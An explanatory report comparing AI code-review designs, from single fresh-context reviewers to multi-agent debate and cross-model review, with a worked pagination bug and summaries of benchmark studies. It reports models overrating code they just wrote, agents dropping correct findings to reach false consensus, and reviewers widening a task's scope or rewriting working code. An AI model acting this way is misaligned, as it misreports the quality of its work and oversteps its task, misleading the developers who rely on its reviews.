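# Multi-agent debate or a single fresh-context reviewer for AI code review

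## What AI code review does, and the designs compared

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before the change takes effect. Most teams organise it around the pull request, a set of changes that a developer asks others to examine before merging it into the shared codebase. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the developer usually works on a separate branch of the code, opens the pull request, discusses it with colleagues line by line, revises it and merges it. The colleagues comment on the diff, which is the set of lines that the pull request adds, removes or alters. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes code review as a lighter successor to code inspection, which was a formal meeting with assigned roles. The paper lists several goals for code review, including finding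 defects, improving the code and spreading knowledge of it through the team. The choice between one AI reviewer and several depends almost entirely on how well each finds defects.

Coding agents, language models that write and edit programs with little supervision, now produce so much code that reading it has become the slow step. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had set the goal of doubling output with AI. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company coped mainly by shifting review to AI. The share of pull requests that humans looked at fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The company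 had no limit on AI spending, so the shift is probably sharper there than elsewhere.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. AI review may not relieve the bottleneck, since among the developers whom Newman and colleagues surveyed at one large company, those who used it reported no less difficulty keeping up with the review volume than those who did not.

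### A function with one bug

Suppose that a coding agent has the job of splitting an online shop's catalogue into pages, and opens a pull request with these ten lines of Python:

```python
def get_page(products, page):
    """Return one page of products, 20 to a page, counting from 1."""
    size = 20
    if page < 1:
        page = 1
    pages = len(products) // size
    if page > pages:
        return []
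    start = (page - 1) * size
    return products[start:start + size]
```

The bug is in line 6. The double slash divides and rounds down, so a shop with 45 products gets two pages when it needs three. A request for page 3 returns an empty list, and customers never see the last five products. A quick test with 100 products would miss the bug because the division leaves no remainder.

Lines 4 and 5 are merely odd. They turn page 0 into page 1 instead of giving the error message most programmers would expect. This is deliberate in this shop because an old front page still links to page 0, which the developer mentioned to the agent while it was writing the function.

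So a good review reports line 6 and does not flag lines 4 and 5. The outcomes below are plausible examples, chosen to show how the designs differ. A model's output varies from run to run, and any of the designs can review ten lines correctly by chance.

### One reviewer

In self-review, a model checks its own code in the same session in which it wrote it. Its context, the text that a model takes in when it produces an answer, still contains the whole conversation. That helps with lines 4 and 5, which the model doesn't flag because it can see the remark about the front page. But if the agent tried out its function on a catalogue of 100 products, the context contains that too, and a model that has already worked out 100 divided by 20 may well go over line 6, get 5 again and approve the code. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) calls this anchoring, meaning that the earlier instructions and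 reasoning influence the later judgement. In that case the self-review ends with no findings (a finding is one problem that a reviewer reports), and the bug stays in the code.

A fresh-context reviewer is a model, quite possibly the same one that wrote the code, that reviews the code in a new session without the conversation that produced it. In Song's minimal protocol, the user opens a new session with only the finished work and a standard prompt that asks for factual errors, contradictions, poor fit with the intended setting, possible misreadings and gaps. The reviewer typically works with 5,000 tokens or fewer (a token is roughly a short word or part of one), while the writing session may have accumulated 50,000 or more.

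A fresh-context reviewer doesn't have the catalogue of 100 products in its context, so it might try 45 and find the bug. It doesn't have the remark about the front page either, so it may also wrongly report that lines 4 and 5 hide invalid input.

How much a fresh reviewer should see is a separate design choice. Song also tested a version that receives the original request along with the code, which would prevent the false alarm if the request had mentioned the front page. Reviewers in company systems can often look beyond the code they are given. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the internet infrastructure company's own system, in which agents can open other source files and search the codebase. Such an agent could find the old link on its own.

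### Several reviewers who do not confer

A single reviewer's verdict depends a good deal on chance. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) suggests that a single reviewer can approve everything without checking, or raise many trivial issues and miss the real one. One remedy is to use independent reviewers, which are several fresh-context reviewers that never see one another's findings. A program or another agent pools the findings afterwards. The reviewers can be identical copies or specialists. Cloudflare launches up to seven specialists, each in its own session with a separate brief, such as security, performance or documentation. A coordinating agent then removes duplicates, judges how serious each problem is and posts a single comment.

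Suppose three reviewers check the shop function separately. One reports line 6, another reports lines 4 and 5, and the third approves the code. The pooling rule determines what the code's author receives. Under a union, which keeps every report, the author receives both the bug and the false alarm. Under a majority rule, the author receives neither, since only one reviewer raised each. Qiu and Gill's two-reviewer version takes the union. They compare it with MARS, a design in which three reviewers separately accept or reject a solution, giving reasons and a confidence level, and a "meta-reviewer" reads all three reports and decides.

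A verifier is an agent that reduces false alarms by checking reviewers' findings and dropping those it cannot confirm. A team can add one after a single reviewer or after several. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a commercial system of this kind in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026). Its agents look for bugs in parallel, verify the findings to filter out false positives, and rank the rest by severity. In the shop example, the verifier would run the function with 45 products, ask for page 3, get an empty list and keep that finding. For lines 4 and 5, it would search for code that requests page 0, find that the front page does, and drop the complaint. The author would then get only one finding, a correct one. However, a verifier only checks what other agents have found, so it would not catch the problem in line 6 if no reviewer had noticed it. It can also drop a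 real bug that it fails to reproduce.

### Two things called debate

In the designs described so far, reviewers don't respond to each other. In debate they do, but the term refers to two arrangements with different purposes, and evidence for one doesn't necessarily apply to the other. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) distinguishes them by origin. One began as a way to help a judge oversee AI systems. The other, which some researchers call deliberation, began as a way to get better answers from a group of models.

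Most people who build code reviewers use "multi-agent debate" to mean the deliberating kind, in which several model instances produce answers, read one another's, and revise their own over one or more rounds, until a vote, a consensus or a judge's decision ends the exchange. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) classifies the many variants by who takes part, how the exchange proceeds and how the group settles on a result. *Adversarial Review* uses a very small version, with one reviewer and one critic. The reviewer writes a review, the critic challenges or revises it, and the reviewer responds, for at most five rounds, while the code stays unchanged. The critic resembles a verifier, except that the reviewer can argue back.

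Suppose three agents review the shop function, form the same first opinions as before, and then confer. In a good second round, the agent that found the bug gives the example of 45 products, and the other two work through it and agree. One of them has also searched the codebase and points out the link to page 0. The group reports only line 6. In a bad second round, the agent that found the bug reads two reviews that don't mention it, along with a confident remark that dividing by the page size is standard practice, and withdraws its correct finding. This is called false consensus, which means the agents agree on something that the evidence in the code does not support. Qiu and Gill found it in their own system before they changed the prompts.

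In the other kind of debate, the agents argue opposite sides and do not try to agree. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* for questions too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two agents play a zero-sum game in which they take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In later work, the judge is sometimes a model weaker than the debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares such models with human judges.

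For the shop function, one agent argues for merging the code and the other argues against it. The opponent tells the judge to try 45 products and ask for page 3. The judge, who may not have read the function, can run that one case and see the empty list. If the opponent then attacks lines 4 and 5, the defender can point to the front page, and the judge can check that too. Ideally, the judge needs to examine only the few points on which the two sides disagree.

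*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) models consensus-seeking and competitive debate as two different games. In the first, agents A and B share one payoff, the probability that their answers match, P(Y_A = Y_B), given the question and the messages so far. In the second, each agent is assigned an answer and tries to convince the judge of it. This is a simplification, because actual reviewers follow a prompt and don't maximise a formula, but it is useful for showing that neither payoff includes correctness. Agents can agree on a wrong answer, and a debater can win with a misleading argument if the judge doesn't see through it.

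### Counting hits and misses

To compare designs, researchers count. Precision is the share of reported findings that are real problems, and recall is the share of real problems that are reported. Suppose a pull request contains 10 real bugs and a reviewer reports 8 findings, of which 5 are correct. Precision is 5/8, or 62.5%. Recall is 5/10, or 50%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.625 × 0.5 / 1.125 = 55.6%

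The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a reviewer can't get a high F1 through high recall alone. If a 1,000-line change has 10 faulty lines, a reviewer that flags every line has a recall of 100% and a precision of 1%. Its F1 is about 2%, while an ordinary average would be about 50%.

On the shop function, the fresh-context reviewer that reported both places has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%. With the verifier added, all three are 100%. The self-review that reported nothing has a recall of zero and an undefined precision. Measured scores tend to be much lower. Song planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of work, some code and some prose, and the fresh-context reviewer averaged 4.5 findings per piece, of which 1.4 were right. Its F1 was 28.6% overall and 40.7% on the code.

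F1 gives a false alarm and a missed bug the same weight, and few teams would. A missed bug does its harm later, often to somebody else, and how much depends on what the code does. Here, it leaves five products that nobody can buy. Anthropic gives the example of a one-line change to a live service that looked routine but would have stopped users from logging in. Each false alarm takes up a developer's time straight away, because somebody has to find out that it is false. In the survey that Kerner reports, 74% said that a person always or usually confirms the problems an AI reviewer raises. Developers who keep finding nothing may also stop reading closely, and then miss a real bug that the review did report. Where a coding agent acts on findings without a human check, a false alarm can create a bug. An agent that "fixed" lines 4 and 5 would break the shop's front page.

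A team that handles payments may accept many false alarms to catch a few more bugs, while a team already short of reviewers may prefer fewer false alarms even if it misses some bugs. People who build and study these systems disagree about which design serves either team best. Some think a single fresh-context reviewer provides most of the benefit, and that the extra bugs more agents find don't justify the added expense. Supporters of debate think reviewers who must answer one another's objections will catch errors that each would have missed alone. A third group prefers several reviewers working separately, because they think independent readings find more bugs and agents that confer can talk each other out of correct findings.

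## The case for one reviewer with a fresh context

People who favour a single fresh-context reviewer blame poor self-review on anchoring. When an agent is asked to check its work at the end of a session, its context is full of its own choices and reasons, and agreeing with them is the easiest way to continue the text. Slides on coding agents from UT Austin make this argument with a caveat: "The new context is not automatically smarter." It helps because it is independent, containing neither an earlier approval nor the agent's reasons for thinking the code is right.

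Song compares fresh-context review to asking a colleague to read code because its author knows too well what it is supposed to do. With a language model, a new session takes the colleague's place. The user pays for one more session with a short input and needs no coordinating program or second supplier. If this delivers most of the benefit, anyone proposing a larger design has to show what it adds.

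Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reports that its separate reviewing agent catches an average of two bugs in each pull request that Devin writes, about 58% of them severe. But this count doesn't show whether starting a new session helped the reviewer find them. Testing that requires comparing reviews done with and without the history from the coding session.

### Why the writing session might review badly

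The best evidence for anchoring on code comes from an experiment that kept the code the same and changed the context in which the model rated it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from open-source projects, and then rate how likely each patch was to be correct. The projects' own tests determined which patches worked. In one version, the patch appeared in a new context as something a user had supplied. In another, the model wrote the patch and rated it in the next turn of the same conversation. In a third, it did both in a single response.

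The researchers scored the ratings by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. Random ratings would score 0.5. Ratings given in a new context scored 0.99, those given in the next turn 0.92, and those given in the single response 0.89. So the model misordered about one pair in a hundred in a new context and about eleven in a hundred in the single response. Most of the drop came from failing patches, whose ratings rose more than those of working patches.

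Telling a model that it wrote a patch made little difference. In a related test on insecure patches, such statements typically moved the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. AUROC also stayed at 0.99 when Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, even when the conversation was laid out as if Claude had written them. The bias seems to occur only when the model really wrote the code and rates it later in the same conversation, and a new session removes the second condition. However, the finding comes from short exchanges about issues that the researchers picked because a weaker model had failed them. Results may differ after an agent has spent an afternoon editing code and running tests, and rating a whole patch is easier than locating the bug in it.

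Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found a related effect and named it the self-correction blind spot. Tsui planted the same error in two places. A user's message might state that 1 + 1 is 3, or the model's own answer might begin with that statement, and Tsui then measured how often the model still reached the right answer:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own answer) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

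A model that recovers from 80 of 100 errors in the user's message but only 28 of 100 in its own answer has a blind spot of 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average over 14 open models was 64.5%. People sometimes misread this relative loss as the share of their own mistakes that models miss. The planted errors ranged from slips in trivial questions to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions. Some tests also used logic puzzles, but none of the errors were in code.

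Tsui attributes the blind spot to training on polished example answers, which rarely show a writer correcting a mistake. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, and training one small model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced it by 76.0%. The models evidently had the knowledge but did not use it. A fresh session is one way to get them to use it, and a simpler way might be to add a prompt in the old session.

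The 64.5% is weaker support for present-day code review than it looks, because all 14 models answered without first reasoning at length, and coding agents now mostly run on reasoning models. In those, Tsui found a small or even negative blind spot. A 70-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek recovered from 91.6% of errors in its own answers to school mathematics problems and 88.9% of the same errors in a user's message. Tsui also took errors that models had made unprompted and presented them as somebody else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, which Tsui calls a lower bound on what they had the knowledge to catch. This figure is more relevant than the 64.5% to a team choosing a review design because it concerns natural errors, and it suggests a modest gain. Reasoning doesn't remove the problem, though, since Khullar and colleagues found that GPT-5, a reasoning model,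 overrated its own failing patches.

The length of the context is a simpler explanation. Anthropic's *Best practices* for its coding agent warns that performance degrades as the context window (the most text the model can take in at once) fills up. Song cites two supporting studies. Liu and colleagues found that models use the middle of a long text less than its beginning and end, and Hong and colleagues found that the performance of 18 models fell as the input got longer. A reviewer that reads only ten lines avoids this problem, but if it opens forty source files to understand them, it fills its own context and loses much of this advantage.

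A model's preference for its own output is the weakest of the proposed mechanisms. Early studies reported that models favour their own answers, but *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model is right to do so when its answers are better. *Style, Not Self* (2026) deals with this by having other models judge the same pairs of short Python programs. Claude Haiku chose its own program over DeepSeek's in 75.2% of cases. On the same pairs, Gemini chose Claude's program in 63.4% of cases, and DeepSeek chose Claude's over its own in 64.2%.

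That leaves about 11 points of apparent favouritism, much of which came from a preference for documented code. When only one program had a docstring (a description like the one in the second line of the shop function), Haiku picked that program 84% of the time, and 76% of the time when it had written neither program. After the researchers put all the code into a uniform style, no significant self-preference remained. Even a strong self-preference would be a reason to use a different model rather than a new session, because the same model has the same preferences in every session.

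### Song's comparison

Song's Cross-Context Review tests the practical claim directly. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten Python functions, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts. Each piece contained five planted errors, 150 in all, which matched the five points in the review prompt. For example, one planted bug made a function that counts business days exclude Sundays but include Saturdays. The same model then reviewed each piece three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews. A program matched findings to planted errors by line number, shared keywords and type of error.

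| Review | What the model saw | Precision | Recall | F1, all work | F1, code only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The finished work | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | 40.7% |
| One self-review | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% | 37.0% |
| Fresh session with the request | The work and the original prompt | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% | 34.1% |
| Second self-review | The conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 31.9% |

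The second self-review tests whether a fresh session helps only because it is another look. It found fewer real errors than the first self-review and raised more false alarms, which suggests that another look is not enough.

The first version of the paper claimed that the fresh session beat all three alternatives. Song withdrew most of that claim in the second version. On re-examining the records, Song found that 92% of the findings in the third run of the single self-review appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song excluded the run because nobody could confirm that the findings were the model's unedited output. Its F1 was 19.4%, against 25.7% and 28.6% in the other two runs, so excluding it raised the self-review's average. Song also admitted testing only the first run for significance. The fresh session scored 37.2% in that run and 25.0% and 23.7% in the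 next two, and it ranked first in only one of the three.

When results are averaged over the remaining runs, the fresh session clearly beats only the second self-review (p = 0.004). The p-value is 0.057 against the fresh session that also saw the request and 0.26 against a single self-review, where a difference this large would occur fairly often by chance. All three comparisons would have been significant if the doubtful run had been kept.

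Song's data therefore no longer establish the result that supporters of fresh review most need, which is that a developer who now types "check your work" would do better to open a new session. The data don't establish that the two are equal either, since 30 pieces of work are too few to settle a difference of 1.5 points. They still support opening a new session for a second review after one self-review. Khullar and colleagues' ratings are now better evidence for the broader claim than the experiment that was designed to test it.

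A difference in language also weakens the comparison. The fresh sessions wrote their reviews in English, while the self-reviews and the list of planted errors were in Korean. English may have helped the model reason, but it may also have lowered the fresh sessions' scores, because the program that matched reviews to the list looked for shared keywords.

In a follow-up, *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) improved how the matching program handled Korean word endings and inexact matches, and the fresh session's F1 rose nine points to 37.6%. Song attributes the rise to the new program and reports that the original fresh reviews score about as high under it. The change in scoring thus moved F1 by more than the seven points that separate the best and worst conditions in the original table, so small differences between reviewers on this test deserve little trust.

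The follow-up, which Song wrote before correcting the first paper, tested whether a second round improves on one fresh review. The new reviewer saw the first reviewer's questions, those questions with answers from a separate session playing the author, or only the work itself. All three versions scored lower than stopping after one review. With questions and answers, recall rose from 52.9% to 60.7%, but false alarms rose from 5.2 to 8.5 per piece and F1 fell to 30.3%. The second round found about one more real error for every nine false alarms it added. Some reviewers also began to criticise the author's answers instead of the work.

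The completely fresh second review did worst, with an F1 of 26.3%, but Song's scoring lowered its precision whenever both reviews reported the same real error. A real system would merge those duplicates. Leaving them out and recalculating from the average counts gives an F1 of roughly 35% for two fresh reviews and 41% for one, so a single review still leads, but by less. Its lead also depends on F1 weighting misses and false alarms equally, and two reviews found more of the errors.

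### What the reviewer needs to know

A fresh-context reviewer needs the specification, meaning whatever states what the code has to do. Suppose the request for the shop function had also said that sold-out products should stay off the page. This rule can't be inferred from the ten lines of code, so a reviewer that sees only the code cannot report that it is missing, however capable the model.

Song's results seem to point the other way, since the fresh session that saw the original prompt scored lower than the one that didn't. It even caught fewer omissions, 13% against 19%. Song hypothesizes that any trace of how the work came about may anchor the reviewer. A likelier explanation is that the prompt was of little use in this test. The planted errors were mostly bugs, wrong facts and contradictions, which a reviewer can spot without knowing what the user asked for. The results are therefore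 weak evidence about reviewing code that runs well but does the wrong thing.

Other experiments give no sign that seeing the specification harms a fresh review. In Khullar and colleagues' experiment, models that rated patches in a new context could see the issue text, and they told good patches from bad almost perfectly. Khullar and colleagues also suggest that a monitor can avoid the bias by reading the transcript in a new context. On that view, the history does harm when the model continues from it, but not when the model examines it as a document. Song's view is that the history itself is the problem. Giving a new session the full writing conversation to read could show which view is right, but neither experiment on code did this.

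Until somebody runs that test, it seems safest to give the reviewer the decisions but not the agent's reasoning. The developer's remark that an old front page still links to page 0 is a decision about what the code must do, so the reviewer should have it. The agent's trial with 100 products and its report that everything passed could lead the reviewer to overlook line 6. An agent that writes the handover itself can mix the two. GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent* describes a reviewer built into the company's command-line coding tool. The main agent passes this reviewer its current plan, design, code or tests. A plan contains both requirements and the choices that the review is supposed to question.

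*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Jin and Chen that models overcorrect when they judge whether code meets its requirements. A specification with more requirements may therefore produce more false alarms as well as more real findings.

A reviewer also needs access to the sources and tools required to check the work. Song put the first paper through fresh reviews. One session found 15 errors, including numbers in the summary that disagreed with the tables. Another, focused on the references, found that 7 of the 15 entries had wrong or invented author names, which the earlier review had missed. Even then, the first published version credited Tsui with figures that Tsui's paper does not contain. A reviewer cannot check a claim against a source it cannot open, however independent it is. A code reviewer needs the project's other files, the documentation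 for the libraries the project uses and somewhere to run the function.

### A reviewer from another model family

A model reviewing its own code in a new session no longer sees the earlier conversation, but it has the same training. If gaps in that training led it to write a bug, they may also keep it from noticing the bug. Another set of slides from UT Austin therefore recommends a reviewer from a different model family, with Claude checking the work of OpenAI's Codex agent and Codex checking Claude's. This still uses one fresh-context reviewer and takes about the same effort.

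Xiang and colleagues tested the idea on 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, which collects recent programming-contest tasks with hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, running in Codex, each wrote solutions, then reviewed their own drafts and the other's. The reviewer saw the problem statement and the draft but none of the writer's earlier work. It could not run anything and had to return a complete program, either the draft unchanged or a corrected version. The table shows the share of programs that passed all the tests and the number of drafts the review repaired or broke.

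| Writer | No review | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% (21 repaired, 6 broken) | 89.7% (26 repaired, 5 broken) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 82.8% (3 repaired, 13 broken) | 91.4% (3 repaired, 3 broken) |

The top row supports fresh review in general. GPT-5.5 gained 12.9 points when a second session of the same model, given the specification, reviewed its work (significant at p = 0.022 after correction for multiple tests). The baseline was no review at all, so a self-review in the original session might have done as well. Using Claude as the reviewer instead rescued six more of the 116 programs, a difference that may be due to chance.

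In the bottom row, Claude's drafts already passed on 106 of the 116 problems, so the reviewer had only ten failures to repair. GPT-5.5 broke 13 of the working programs, so even if it had repaired all ten failures, the review would have left fewer working programs than it started with. A review that changes code helps only if it fixes more programs than it breaks, and that gets harder as the writer gets better.

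Diversity alone can't explain this pattern, because both mixed pairs were diverse and only one gained. The reviewer's strength relative to the writer fits the pattern better. Xiang and colleagues cite Olausson and colleagues, who found that models repaired code best when the repairing model was stronger than the one that wrote the draft. A team can get a stronger reviewer by paying for a better model or by training one for the job, as OpenAI did with CriticGPT. But on these problems, a team with access to Claude Opus 4.7 would have done at least as well by having it write the code and skipping the review. Xiang and colleagues are cautious about generalizing because they tested one pair of models on self-contained puzzles, and the direct comparison between the two mixed orders was not significant.

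The result also depends on requiring the reviewer to return a program. In the cases Xiang and colleagues read by hand, harmful reviews tended to discard a sound approach and start again, while helpful ones fixed a single fault and kept the rest. In one review, GPT-5.5 replaced a working method for finding medians with one that failed. The researchers suggest asking the reviewer to decide first whether the draft needs changing.

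GitHub's reviewer, Rubber Duck, returns a short list of concerns but does not edit files. The main agent decides what to do about them. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* covered its release in April 2026, when GPT-5.4 reviewed the work of Claude models. The main agent can call the reviewer after drafting a plan, after writing complex code, and after writing tests but before running them. In one of GitHub's examples, the reviewer found a loop that overwrote the same entry on every pass, so three of four search categories silently dropped out of every query.

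GitHub tested the pairing on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of large coding problems from real projects that has some flaws. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Rubber Duck closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 alone. That share can sound bigger than the gain itself, since closing three quarters of a four-point gap, for example, would add only three points. GitHub reported a gain over Sonnet alone of 3.8% on problems that span three or more files and normally take at least 70 steps, and 4.8% on the hardest problems. These are useful gains on difficult work, but they were reported by GitHub, which sells the tool.

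GitHub's results don't isolate the effect of the second model family. GitHub compared the pair with Sonnet alone and with Opus alone, but not with a second Sonnet session reviewing the first, which might have closed part of the same gap. Some of the gain may also come from criticism of the plan, where GitHub expects the biggest benefit. A reviewer that first sees the work as a finished pull request is too late to provide that criticism.

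In May 2026 GitHub (2026) extended the feature so that a Claude model reviews sessions led by a GPT model and GPT-5.5 reviews sessions led by Claude. The second pairing resembles the one whose results got worse on the contest problems. It may do better in GitHub's tool, because the agent that wrote the code can reject a mistaken concern, whereas a mistaken rewrite in Xiang and colleagues' experiment went straight to the tests. But that agent judges the criticism in the same session that produced the code, which brings back some of the original problem.

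## The case for debate between reviewers

When GitHub's reviewer raises a concern, the agent that wrote the code decides whether to accept it. Supporters of debate would have an agent that didn't write the code test the concern first. A reviewer that has to answer an opponent must back each finding with specific lines of code and an input that makes them fail. If it can't, the finding is dropped before a developer spends time on it.

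If a verifier fails to reproduce a real bug, it drops the finding, whereas in a debate the reviewer can reply with a better test case. The opponent can also add a bug that the reviewer missed, or argue that the reviewer has found only a symptom of a fault elsewhere in the program. Voting can't add a missed bug or a new diagnosis, because it only chooses among existing answers.

The argument for a fresh context also supports debate. Khullar and colleagues found that models overrate code they have just written in the same conversation. A fresh reviewer that double-checks its own findings is also judging something it has just written, so it may overrate those findings too. On this view, a team that uses a new session to review code should also have the review checked in a separate session.

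### The procedure from 2023

Two papers from May 2023 set the pattern that most debate systems follow. In one of them, *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of one model debate. Each copy first answers a question alone. A program then shows it the other copies' answers and reasoning and prompts it to update its own. This repeats for a set number of rounds, and by the end the copies usually agree on one answer.

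In one of their examples, the task is to count the gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy correctly answered 595, while the other reached 225 by guessing. After reading the correct solution, the mistaken copy fixed its count of rubies but miscounted the emeralds and got 560. A round later it wrote that it agreed with 595. That last message contains no calculation, and the copy could just as well have agreed with a wrong answer.

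Du and colleagues noticed the risk. They described the copies as "agreeable" and found that prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. The group sometimes reached the right answer even when every copy started out wrong, but it also sometimes converged on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it. Three copies of GPT-3.5 debating for two rounds solved 82% of a set of arithmetic problems, compared with 67% for one copy and 69% for a majority vote.

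Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, gave the agents fixed roles to counter what they call degeneration of thought, in which a model that has become confident of an answer produces nothing new when asked to reflect on it. One debater proposes an answer, another has instructions to disagree and give reasons, and a judge reads the exchange. The judge decides after each round whether the correct answer has emerged, and ends the debate if it has. If no correct answer has emerged after three rounds, the judge has to extract one from the transcript.

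In one example, a circle rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. It turns four times, because the trip around the large circle adds one turn to the three given by the ratio of the radii. A model reflecting alone confirmed the wrong answer of three, while in a debate the opposing debater pointed out the extra turn.

The amount of disagreement mattered here too. Debaters did best when told to argue moderately, and worse when they had to disagree on every point. Answers also got worse when the debate had to continue after the judge would have stopped it, and when a third or fourth debater joined.

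Both papers used models that are now old, on tasks such as arithmetic and translation. Xiang and colleagues point out that this line of work studied open-ended reasoning rather than programs that can run. Code review also differs from arithmetic because it produces a list of any length rather than a single answer, so two agents can reach agreement by keeping every item or by dropping whatever either of them disputes.

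### A reviewer and a critic

Qiu and Gill built Adversarial Review to preserve the exchange between agents while using as few agents as possible. Besides the reviewer and the critic, it has a main agent that writes the code. In the experiments, all three ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The process has two loops. The inner loop is the exchange between reviewer and critic. Qiu and Gill allow no edits to the code during this loop, so that the agents can't start rewriting it together while they still disagree about what is wrong. The critic gets the code, the original request and the review, and is prompted to check whether each reported bug is real and whether the reviewer missed any.

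The outer loop starts once the reviewer and critic agree. The main agent edits the code to match the agreed review, logs the changes and submits the new version to a new inner loop. The process ends only when the reviewer finds no flaws on its first pass and the critic agrees immediately. If the critic objects and the reviewer then persuades it, the code still goes through another cycle, because a version they disagreed about might not be ready.

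Qiu and Gill first tested the design on 105 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, 57 of them hard, and scored the main agent's program after its last edit.

| Design | Agents, including the writer | Solved, all 105 problems | Solved, 57 hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| Self-review | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 |
| Two independent reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 |
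| MARS | 5 | 82% | 39 |
| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87% | 43 |

The figures for MARS, the design with three separate reviewers and a meta-reviewer, come from the paper's results table. The paper's text gives 85% and 43 hard problems instead, but the gains it reports over the simpler designs, five points and three hard problems, match only the table's figures.

If these results hold up, they weaken the case for a single reviewer, which made no difference to the overall score, while adding a critic raised it by ten points. However, the main agent edited the program only once in the single-reviewer condition, whereas Adversarial Review kept sending the program back until a review found no problems. Some of the ten points may therefore come from repeated review and editing, which a team could also get by calling a single reviewer after every edit, but the paper doesn't include that condition.

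Qiu and Gill also did not test any of their differences for statistical significance. If the two sets of results are treated as separate samples of 105 problems each, a ten-point gain has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Both designs were tested on the same problems, so a problem-by-problem comparison might narrow the margin, but it would require the results for each problem.

### Finding the deeper cause

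Qiu and Gill then used SWE-bench Verified, a 500-issue version of SWE-bench. They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the procedure as a page of instructions, and it ran the procedure by itself. It resolved 75.2% of the issues with Adversarial Review, 72.6% with MARS and 71.6% with no review. Adversarial Review resolved 18 more issues than no review and used about 4.5 times as many tokens.

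One of the issues, in the charting library matplotlib, shows what supporters hope a critic will do. When several charts share an axis, a user can hide the labels on the inner ones, but clearing a chart made the hidden labels reappear because the function that clears an axis also wiped its stored label settings. Without review, the agent left that function alone and added 45 lines in another file to restore the settings afterwards. With MARS, it did much the same in 50 lines. Both patches failed the hidden tests.

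In Adversarial Review, the reviewer at first made the same mistake. The critic objected immediately, the reviewer agreed, and the main agent removed the excessive reset from the function that clears the axis. Its patch was about 20 lines long and passed. A single reviewer making that mistake would have sent the main agent to the wrong file.

The same procedure did harm on another issue. A user of astropy, an astronomy library, had asked for a `header_rows` option for writing tables in a certain text format. Without review, the agent added the option in a 24-line patch that passed the tests. During planning in Adversarial Review, the reviewer asked what would happen if somebody called the library's `read()` function separately. The critic didn't reject the question as outside the request, so the main agent wrote a new `read()` method and removed an existing setting. The patch grew to 32 lines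 and failed the tests. Qiu and Gill call this scope creep and suggest a critic that checks whether each concern belongs to the task.

The researchers chose these two cases, and the overall result can't show how often each kind occurs. It also can't separate the effect of debate from the effect of an extra review. Qiu and Gill didn't test a single reviewer on this benchmark because a full run of each method would take more than 300 hours. Adversarial Review also reviewed a written plan before the agent edited the code, while MARS reviewed only the finished change, so the plan review alone might explain the small lead over MARS. The 3.6-point gain over no review has a margin of error of about 5.5 points if the two runs are treated as separate samples.

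### When agents agree too easily

SWE-PRBench is the most direct test of whether debate finds more real problems, because it scores the review, while the previous two benchmarks score the final code. Qiu and Gill ran only the inner loop on its 100 real GitHub pull requests. A model grader, GPT-5.2, compared the agents' comments with human reviewers' comments. The grader's agreement with human annotators was 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

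Debate came last here, with Adversarial Review scoring an F1 of 0.457, against 0.495 for one reviewer, 0.501 for MARS and 0.503 for two independent reviewers. The same reviewer and critic had come first on the contest problems. They may have done worse here because every weak finding lowers precision in a scored review, while on a contest problem it does little damage if the program still passes its tests.

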